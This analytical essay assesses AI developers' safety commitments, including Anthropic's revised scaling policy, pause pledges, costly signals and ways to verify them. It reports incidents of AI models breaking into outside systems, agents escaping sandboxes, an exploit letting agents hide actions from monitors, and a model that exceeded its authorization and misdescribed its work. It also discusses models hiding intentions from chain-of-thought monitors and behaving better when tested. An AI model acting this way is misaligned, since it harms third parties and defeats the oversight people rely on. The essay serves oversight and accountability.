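Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, it would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

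Anthropic kept an important part of its safety promises in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices build biological weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, and waiting for proof would have been easier.

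The safeguards also took considerable work. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advised on carrying out the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many departments had to cooperate and that the company had to deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a very similar policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost as reasonable. Keeping this promise is therefore fairly good evidence of reliability, although it did not require Anthropic to stop work on its best model.

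At the same release, Anthropic departed from another original promise. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know the next level's requirements before it needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign" tests, which were still missing.

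Anthropic had rewritten the promise about seven months before it would have come due. The company disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from the page that listed its policy versions, but the main list did not highlight it. Someone who remembered only the 2023 promise could easily have thought it still applied.

### The pledge to pause

The original policy also implied a promise that was much harder to keep. Anthropic had presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, so it would have to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It also turned a demanding standard of protection against theft by state-backed attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its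 existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

The company gave three main reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. And a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models.

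In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

The pledge had always included an exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

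Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he argues that promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, so a rigid one can force a company to spend effort on the wrong things. He thinks, for example, that the focus on protecting weights may have led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

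He also argues that Anthropic would do little good by pausing alone. For a long time, it might be able neither to show that its models were safe nor to convince others that they were dangerous. A pause during that period could look like a false alarm while less careful companies carried on. He thinks such policies were meant to push developers to improve safeguards and to give lawmakers tested rules to adopt, and that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals.

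### Learning from experience or backing out

The ASL-3 work gives Karnofsky's argument some support. It suggests that a public standard can push a company to act even when the company is free to change the standard, because missing it would be embarrassing. He also identifies a harmful side effect of the pledge, which is that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection in that time without a pause or something close to it, so such a declaration would have been extremely damaging to the company.

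Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion, although they first reacted badly to the change. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they prefer a company that admits what it will not do to one that keeps the promise on paper and then uses the exception or persuades itself that the extra risk is small.

The trouble with this defense is that if a company can rewrite a promise once it becomes hard to keep, others must rely on the company's judgment, just as they would without a promise. Anthropic changed its pledge as it approached the thresholds that would have made the pledge burdensome. The timing alone doesn't show whether it had learned from experience or had never meant to accept that burden. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made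 them.

Anthropic denies that it can change its policy at will. In 2025 its spokesperson told Obsolete that the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy must propose any change, and that the board must then approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This procedure may prevent a hasty decision by one executive, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. Nobody outside Anthropic's own structure has to agree to a change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. The company has published marked-up copies of many revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but only after the company has decided.

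Revising a pledge openly still has value. Since February 2026, nobody has had good reason to count on Anthropic to pause on its own, and it is better for governments to know this in advance than to discover it during an emergency. But anyone who had already joined the company or argued against regulation because of the pledge acted on a false impression, and openness cannot undo what they did.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that its old rules were too weak. Version 3 does contain some stricter rules. The new reports must cover certain models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, and the company must make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But most of the additions require Anthropic to publish information or pursue goals, while the pledge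 it dropped could have required it to stop development.

Observers therefore have good reason to trust Anthropic's specific, near-term promises more than its distant, expensive ones. Other developers may deserve less trust. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency.

### Late documents and Meta's mixed record

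A late document is easier to spot than a weak safeguard. In 2025 Google DeepMind released its flagship Gemini model and, as Obsolete noted, took weeks to publish a safety report, which had little detail when it appeared in April. Google told TechCrunch at the time that it considered the release experimental, which may explain the delay, but people were already using the model without the information the report was meant to provide.

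Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the 16 that signed the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues did not score it. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. The delay was a small failure compared with the broken Superalignment pledge, but xAI had chosen the deadline itself and could have met it without slowing any research.

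Meta met two-thirds of the White House indicators, the same share as Amazon, but Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta met any of the three indicators on securing model weights. Meta has long let anyone download the weights of many of its models, so it has fewer weights to protect. This is only a partial excuse, because the commitment covered unreleased weights.

### Who found the 2026 incidents

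In 2026 several developers had to disclose that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to report them. Both support a bill in Congress to license independent organizations that would check developers' safety work, which gives them a reason to make this argument. Their argument fits some of the incidents better than others.

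OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage by Fortune. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too. Hugging Face first announced the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this the next day, eight days after the attack ended.

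Anthropic took much longer to discover its problem. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody at Anthropic noticed at the time. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest tests, but only nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

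These delays reflect both how well a developer detects incidents and how willing it is to report them. OpenAI did better at detection, with help from a victim that had already gone public. Anthropic's disclosure is probably better evidence of candor, because there was no public sign that anyone else had connected its models to the breaches. This evidence is not conclusive, since the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to every developer's testing, and Anthropic may have feared that someone would eventually find out.

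Notifying those affected can be slow too. In another case, AI agents accessed a Medicare portal in June, but Australia did not receive a report until September. The delay matters because a system's owners can't check for damage until they know about the access. Meta had also disclosed an incident by early August, and Google later disclosed a breach of its own.

The incidents companies disclose may not be typical. If OpenAI did keep quiet about other incidents, as outside researchers allege, its eight-day response to the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence of how it handles incidents that no victim has already made public. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic found its breaches only after a competitor's announcement prompted it to look.

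## Costly signals of reform

After the incidents of 2026, AI developers did more than report what had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its training and canceled a model, Anthropic halted some of its tests, and Meta claimed to have delayed a release. The companies seemed to give something up by taking these steps, so the steps could be better evidence of reform than another promise. The strength of this evidence depends on whether an unreformed company would have done the same.

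### When a signal separates the reformed from pretenders

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see how productive applicants are, but can see how much education they have. Spence assumed for simplicity that education makes nobody more productive, and that it costs less productive people more to obtain. In his example, employers pay 2 to applicants with enough education and 1 to the rest. Each unit of education costs a productive applicant 0.5 and an unproductive one 1. If employers require one and a half units, productive applicants study because the extra 1 in wages exceeds their cost of 0.75, while unproductive applicants don't because their cost would be 1.5. Education therefore shows employers which applicants are productive.

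A developer with a bad record is in the applicant's position. Let B be what it gains if others believe that it has reformed, such as a milder law, a cheaper settlement or staff who stay. A signal separates reformed developers from pretenders when

cost to a reformed developer ≤ B < cost to a pretender

Suppose a developer gains 10 if observers believe it has reformed, and that by pausing training a reformed developer loses 6 and a pretender loses 12. Only the reformed developer gains more than it loses, so only it pauses, and the pause proves reform. If a pretender would lose only 8, both would pause and observers would learn nothing.

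A pause can cost a reformed developer less than it costs a pretender, because the reformed developer wants the safety work done anyway and so gets something for the lost time. The length of the pause also matters. If both costs grow in proportion to its length, the pause that costs a reformed developer 6 and a pretender 8 would separate the two if it were between 25 and 67 percent longer. At one and a half times the length, for example, it would cost them 9 and 12. A much longer pause would cost too much even for a reformed developer. If each week costs both of them the same, no length will separate them.

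A scandal also raises B, the benefit of being believed. For a company facing lawsuits and questions from senators, B may be 20 instead of 10, and a pretender will then send a signal that costs 12. Companies tend to pause right after a scandal, when pretenders have the most reason to do so.

Few signals completely separate reformed developers from those only pretending to reform, because developers within each group vary. If 90 percent of reformed developers would take a certain step and 30 percent of pretenders would, seeing a developer take it triples the odds that the developer has reformed. An observer who had put the probability of reform at 20 percent should raise it to about 43 percent.

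### Four kinds of cost

James Fearon (1997) applied this reasoning to states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. He distinguished tying hands, where a government incurs a cost later if it breaks its word, from sinking costs, where it pays at once and can't get the money back. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on the government keeping its word. Combining those two features differently gives two more kinds of signal.

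| | Due whatever the promiser does | Depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Due now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Due later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Real signals often combine different kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) first applied the four kinds to AI companies, in a brief for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Their examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. A stronger version would be a contract requiring a developer to pay its customers a large sum if it releases a model without an outside test. An insincere developer could still sign this contract if it negotiated a loose definition of "test" or expected that nobody could prove a breach.

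Pausing a training run is a sunk cost because the developer can't recover the time, whatever it does next. Building a testing facility is also a sunk cost, but an insincere developer can build one and then ignore it, or fund it with money it had already planned to spend. A sunk cost can only reveal what kind of developer was willing to incur it, because it gives the developer no reason to keep its promise afterward.

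Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* how even this can fail. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government gains more from being believed than a restrained one, because it also gets the chance to dominate the others later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept. In the pause example, being believed might be worth 10 to a reformed developer but 15 to a pretender that hopes to win the race while regulators relax. Both would then accept their respective costs of 6 and 12, so the pause would no longer distinguish them. A developer usually gains far less from breaking one promise than a state would from dominating the world, so sunk costs may still help show which companies have reformed.

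A developer that sets up permanent monitoring of its own models takes on installment costs, which fall due over time. An insincere developer can announce the program, get credit for it and later cut the budget. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for Superalignment was a signal of this kind. Quek notes that a signaler that can stop paying its installments may also have to tie its hands to be credible.

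Reducible costs work like a deposit that the developer pays now and gets back, in part or in full, if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and return them only if the government honored its commitment. An AI developer could do the same with cash. A reformed developer would lose little more than the interest. If auditors catch one breach in five, a pretender that plans to break its promise expects to lose a fifth of the deposit, so if B is 10, the deposit must exceed 50 to deter it. The deposit also serves its purpose if a pretender keeps its promise just to get the money back.

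The deposit also avoids a weakness that Schelling saw in bets and penalties, since nobody has to collect the money after a breach. But a pretender can choose lenient auditors, or offer as its deposit an investment that pays off anyway. For example, CSET lists spending on more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost, but that research can also improve a company's products, so a pretender might do it for commercial reasons.

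### How people respond to the four kinds

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
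|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more believable than no cost for every kind of signal except installments, where the difference could easily have been due to chance. A low cost helped only if the country could earn it back. Otherwise, a low-cost signal was no better than none, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender wasn't willing to send a stronger one. Similarly, a company that announces a very short pause risks revealing that it wasn't willing to pause for longer.

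The experiment is only loosely relevant to AI companies, because it concerned threats between imaginary countries and measured people's beliefs, not whether those beliefs were accurate. The wording also seems to have influenced the answers. The costless threat was the same in every row, yet its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so comparisons within a row are safer than those between rows.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner looked for such signals in the behavior of companies. They argued that Anthropic made its safety commitments more credible by holding back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released a similarly capable product, and they counted the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. They were less impressed by the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and limitations, even though Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. But outsiders couldn't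 know how ready Claude was or how much it would have earned, so they couldn't tell how much the delay cost Anthropic.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

Some delays in 2026 are no evidence of a company's intentions because the United States government imposed them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

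OpenAI presented four other steps as its own decisions, and by late October it had resumed most of the work.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
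| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Both resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Canceled in September | OpenAI may build new models on the same base |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it strengthened its containment and monitoring. The company says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold.

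The steps also did not stop OpenAI from releasing its next product, Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company disclosed on 7 August that it was slowing work on the model. OpenAI began releasing it in early September.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay. But Nolan notes that OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing development at the "critical" level of danger until it had better controls. If Astra had reached that level, OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise by slowing down, which is good evidence of reliability but not an extra sacrifice.

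An unreformed company would also have had good reason to stop and repair its containment, because its models had just broken into another company and a second break-in would have exposed it to far greater legal and political trouble. The two-week pause therefore looks like the one that costs 6 and 8. The hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence of reform, because it outlasted the general pause and delayed some of OpenAI's most ambitious work. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of the model's good behavior before going ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

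Observers had to take most of this on trust. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers can show good intentions, considers a signal's "fakeability", or how easy it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for. A training pause is easy to fake because the public can't see what a company's computers are doing. OpenAI also announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described an earlier pause in the company's internal use of a long-running model several weeks after limited access had been restored.

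Monitoring may be a better signal than any of these pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. This is an installment cost, so it becomes stronger evidence the longer OpenAI keeps paying it, provided that outsiders can confirm both the spending and the quality of the monitoring. So far they can do so only in part. In October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

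### The September pause and the canceled model

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also stopped using them internally, which presumably slowed its researchers. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed.

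This pause left evidence that outsiders could check. While testing its defenses, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. The record supports OpenAI's claim that it did serious security work, but it can't show that training stopped. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but apparently didn't say so until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have credited it with a pause that had ended.

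As with the summer pause, fixing the leak was in OpenAI's own interest. But the September pause was a repeat, and a company that only wanted to calm the public after the Hugging Face attack might have hesitated to stop its main work again two months later. OpenAI was still under intense scrutiny, however, which kept B high.

OpenAI gave up more by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that customers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

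OpenAI gave up less by canceling the model because it had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It can also use the canceled model's base for further training, as Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) points out, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

Even a developer that cared only about sales might have canceled the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users. Businesses have little use for an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes what it did. Legal risk could also explain the cancellation, since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed an investigation of AI companies the same week.

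No outside test has settled which explanation is right. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* attributes worrying results from the UK's AI Security Institute to the canceled model, but the institute had tested its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation is still the strongest of OpenAI's four signals, because the company gave up a planned product instead of postponing some training. The signal would have been stronger if customers had been happy with the model and the only objection had been danger to other people.

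### What Anthropic and Meta gave up

Anthropic made its most expensive choice before the summer's incidents. In April 2026 it decided against a broad release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, because of the model's hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defenses first. The company lost potential sales, and no scandal had forced the decision. But it would have faced heavy blame if criminals had used the model, and a 244-page report describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The restraint did not apply to the whole product line for long, since Anthropic had newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in use by the summer.

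After its models broke into three outside companies, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and reassigned engineers. It described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, called the post the most operationally specific that a frontier developer had published about its own incidents. Specific claims are riskier for a developer that is only pretending to reform, because employees and evaluators can contradict them.

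These measures probably cost Anthropic less than canceling a product would. Cyber evaluations bring in no revenue, so halting them is expensive only if a release has to wait for the results. Halting them also leaves the company knowing less about what its models can do. Pausing training environments and moving engineers could slow the next model considerably, but only Anthropic knows by how much. The break-ins happened during cyber evaluations, so even a company with no interest in reform would have halted the evaluations until it had fixed the problem.

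Meta's claim is the weakest. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it helped him argue against stricter limits. The public learned of the delay from him, after the fact, and could not distinguish it from a delay for ordinary technical reasons.

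### Careless rivals and rich companies

Even a sincere company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and the least careful rival may gain the most. Nolan cites experts who say that for this reason no single company can credibly slow down by itself.

Competition can break the separating condition by making the signal more costly for every developer. Suppose rivals' progress adds 5 to the cost of the pause in the earlier example, raising it from 6 to 11 for a reformed developer and from 12 to 17 for a pretender. Being believed is worth only 10, so neither pauses. Observers can then no longer tell them apart, and a reformed developer that keeps training may look like a pretender.

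Wealth can also distort the signal. If a rich pretender feels every cost half as much as a poorer one, a pause that would cost the poorer company 12 costs the rich one only 6, and it will willingly accept that. Meanwhile, a sincere small developer may be unable to afford the pause. The signal then sorts companies by their resources instead of their intentions. Setting the cost as a share of revenue or computing power would help. Asking for something that money can't easily replace, such as time in the lead, would be better still, because a month's delay can hurt a rich leader more than a poor follower.

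### Promising to stop if others do

A developer can avoid losing ground by making its promise conditional. It might promise to stop training above a certain level of danger as long as its main rivals do the same. If they all stop, the extra 5 disappears and the pause costs 6 and 12 again. Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards already works similarly. Conditional promises are particularly useful in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where expectations determine whether firms race.

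Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that rivals in general find it easier to be careful when they know that others are being careful too. If developers and states can't show one another that they mean no harm, he expects more of them to cut corners on safety for fear that someone will take advantage of them.

But a conditional promise is easier to fake than an actual pause, because a pretender can sign one expecting that the condition will never be met. If the chance that all the rivals will agree is 10 percent, a pause that would cost the pretender 12 has an expected cost of 1.2. With B at 10, the pretender would sign unless that chance were above 83 percent. Even this threshold assumes that the pretender would actually pause if all the rivals agreed.

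"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of frontier developers published in July 2026, is meant to make the condition more likely to be met. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It argues that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means to slow down together don't yet exist. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. According to Zvi, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

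The endorsement is a weak signal from the companies because it doesn't commit them to a pause, a date or a level of danger. A developer that wanted to keep racing could endorse it while hoping that the government did nothing. Still, endorsing it makes it harder for the companies to argue against such tools later. The signatures are more informative about the staff, although only a minority signed. Zvi quotes one count, based on LinkedIn's figures for each workforce, that put the share at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google, including DeepMind.

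Even people who fear AI disagree about the letter. Zvi thinks it is about as strong as it could be while still attracting so many important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, thinks it plays down the danger. The letter's vagueness probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that a signature shows little about what the signer would give up.

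Developers could make a conditional promise to pause costlier without waiting for a treaty. Each could name the rivals that have to join, the test result that would trigger a pause, and the minimum length of the pause. Each could also pay a deposit when it signs, which it would forfeit if it refused to pause after the others had. A developer that didn't intend to keep its promise would then risk money from the day it signed, and it could no longer use an undefined condition as an excuse. Rivals would still need a way to find out whether everyone had stopped.

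## Verifying that a promise is kept

People who already doubt a developer can't rely on its word that it has paused. Verification means that someone else checks, using evidence the developer doesn't control. Observers then have to trust the evidence and the people who collect it, so verification helps only if these deserve more trust than the developer does.

People can verify a promise only if it is precise enough that some actions would clearly break it, a breach would leave evidence, and a checker has access to that evidence. Somebody must also impose a consequence if the checker finds a breach.

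OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the company has cut its training clusters off from the internet. A single connection from a cluster to an outside website would disprove the claim about the clusters. It would leave traces in OpenAI's network records and on the website's server, which OpenAI doesn't control. The company also says that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" during training, but that phrase alone doesn't specify what result would count as a failure. Even the more precise claim about the clusters is of little use unless outsiders can inspect the network records and there are consequences if they find a connection.

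### How many inspections are enough

The condition for keeping a promise, G < p × L, sets how likely detection must be. If a developer gains 10 (G) by breaking a promise and loses 15 (L) when caught, the chance of detection (p) must exceed 10 / 15, or two thirds.

A single inspection that catches a breach 30 percent of the time falls far short of this. But a cheating developer has to escape every inspection, so if n inspections are independent, the chance that at least one catches the breach is

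p = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

This comes to 51 percent for two inspections, 65.7 percent for three, and 76 percent for four. Three inspections are just too few. With four, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 11.4, which is more than the gain, so the promise holds.

Inspections are often less independent than they look. If a developer has altered a log to hide a breach, four inspectors who all read that log will miss the breach. Inspectors who use different methods, such as measuring power use, interviewing staff and counting chips, are less likely to all miss the same breach.

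False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose each inspection has a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest developer, and a false accusation carries the same penalty as a true one. Four inspections would then accuse an honest developer 19 percent of the time. Cheating therefore raises a developer's chance of punishment from 19 to 76 percent. This adds an expected loss of 8.6, which is less than the developer gains by cheating. More inspections don't solve this because they also produce more false alarms, so the added loss never exceeds 9.3. Inspectors have to investigate each alarm properly before anyone punishes the developer.

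### What inspectors can't see

These calculations assume that inspectors can look everywhere. If they can see only 60 percent of a developer's activity, and a breach is equally likely to be in any part of it, even perfect inspections catch it only 60 percent of the time. The expected loss is then 9, less than the gain of 10. The table shows how many inspections it takes to deter the breach if each has a 30 percent chance of catching a breach that inspectors can see.

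| Share of activity that inspectors can see | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 60% | No number is enough |

The table makes deterrence look easier than it is, because a developer that plans to cheat will do so where inspectors can't look. The chance of detection is then zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter the developer.

Inspectors need assurance that the developer has declared everything relevant, as well as that its declarations are accurate. They can confirm that ten declared data centers did only permitted work and still know nothing about an undeclared eleventh.

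Nobody can inspect an undeclared data center directly, so inspectors have to look for signs of it in records that other people keep. If suppliers sold a developer 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 85,000, the developer has to explain the other 15,000. Electricity bills and payrolls can expose similar gaps.

An actor that has concealed things before will find it hardest to show that its list is complete. Observers may accept a list from a developer with a clean record because they have no reason to think it left anything out. If a known concealer presented the same list, confirming every entry would do little to remove the suspicion that something was missing. Such an actor has to give inspectors more access than an honest developer would need to, including access to places where it says there is nothing to find.

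### Which AI promises leave evidence

Typical safety promises differ greatly in how easily an outsider could check them. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Promise | Trace it leaves | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Dated results and outside testers' reports | Submit a weaker version, or allow too little time |
| Pause a training run | Idle chips, lower power use, records of computing jobs | Move the run to another site or rename it |
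| Spend a share of compute on safety | Job records and budgets | Relabel product research as safety work |
| Secure model weights | Access logs and results of staged break-ins | Show inspectors a well-guarded copy and hide the others |
| Not train on a model's written reasoning | Training code and the data that graders receive | Reward the reasoning indirectly, or show code from a different run |
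| The model is aligned | No single trace | Train the model to pass the known tests |

A promise to test models before release is the easiest to check because the release is public and outsiders can do some of the testing. Outside groups tested early versions of GPT-5, for example, for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior. But OpenAI's contracts with such testers required them to get its written approval before publishing. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. A published report is therefore good evidence that a test took place, but the absence of a critical report is weaker evidence that the model did well.

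An inspector in a data center could see that its chips were idle, but a paused training run could continue somewhere else. Verifying a pause therefore depends on checking every data center where the run could continue.

OpenAI promised a share of its compute to Superalignment but did not specify which compute would count toward that share or what total it would be measured against. Once those terms are agreed, the share is easy to calculate. "Safety" is also hard to define, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. For this promise, a tighter definition would help verification more than better measuring equipment.

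Logs can show who had permission to copy model weights, but a skilled thief may copy them without leaving an entry. A company can also hire experts to attempt a break-in. If the experts fail, that is useful evidence, but only about attackers of similar skill.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor that reads it may notice that a model intends to cheat. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave such intentions out. The training guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To verify this, an inspector could check what each grader received, but would have to do so for every stage of training, since one exception could be enough to teach the model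 to leave its intentions out.

A developer that kept this promise perfectly might still lose the ability to monitor its models through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of how easy models are to monitor: how well they solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what they write in it. Better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over it. The paper calls the measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Verifying how a developer trains a model therefore doesn't establish that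 its monitoring still works.

Alignment is the hardest to check because it concerns how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. A model may also recognize a test and behave better during it, so OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track how often this happens. Outsiders can verify only narrower claims relevant to alignment, such as how often a model broke its instructions in a particular set of tests.

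### Checking chips and data centers

A pause or a limit on training would be easier to verify if inspectors could check the hardware. Scher and Thiergart examined how governments could check one another's hardware in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, a harder case than most companies present, but many of the same methods would work on companies.

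| What inspectors check | Possible now | Needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Counting them on site and installing cameras | Chips that prove their own location |
| What the chips are doing | Comparing a developer's records with what inspectors see on site | Re-running work in a data center both sides trust, tamper-proof processors |
| Whether a test used the right model | Basic versions of secure hardware, available or nearly so | Protection against state attackers |
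| What the records leave out | Interviews and whistleblowers | AI inspectors that both sides trust with secrets |

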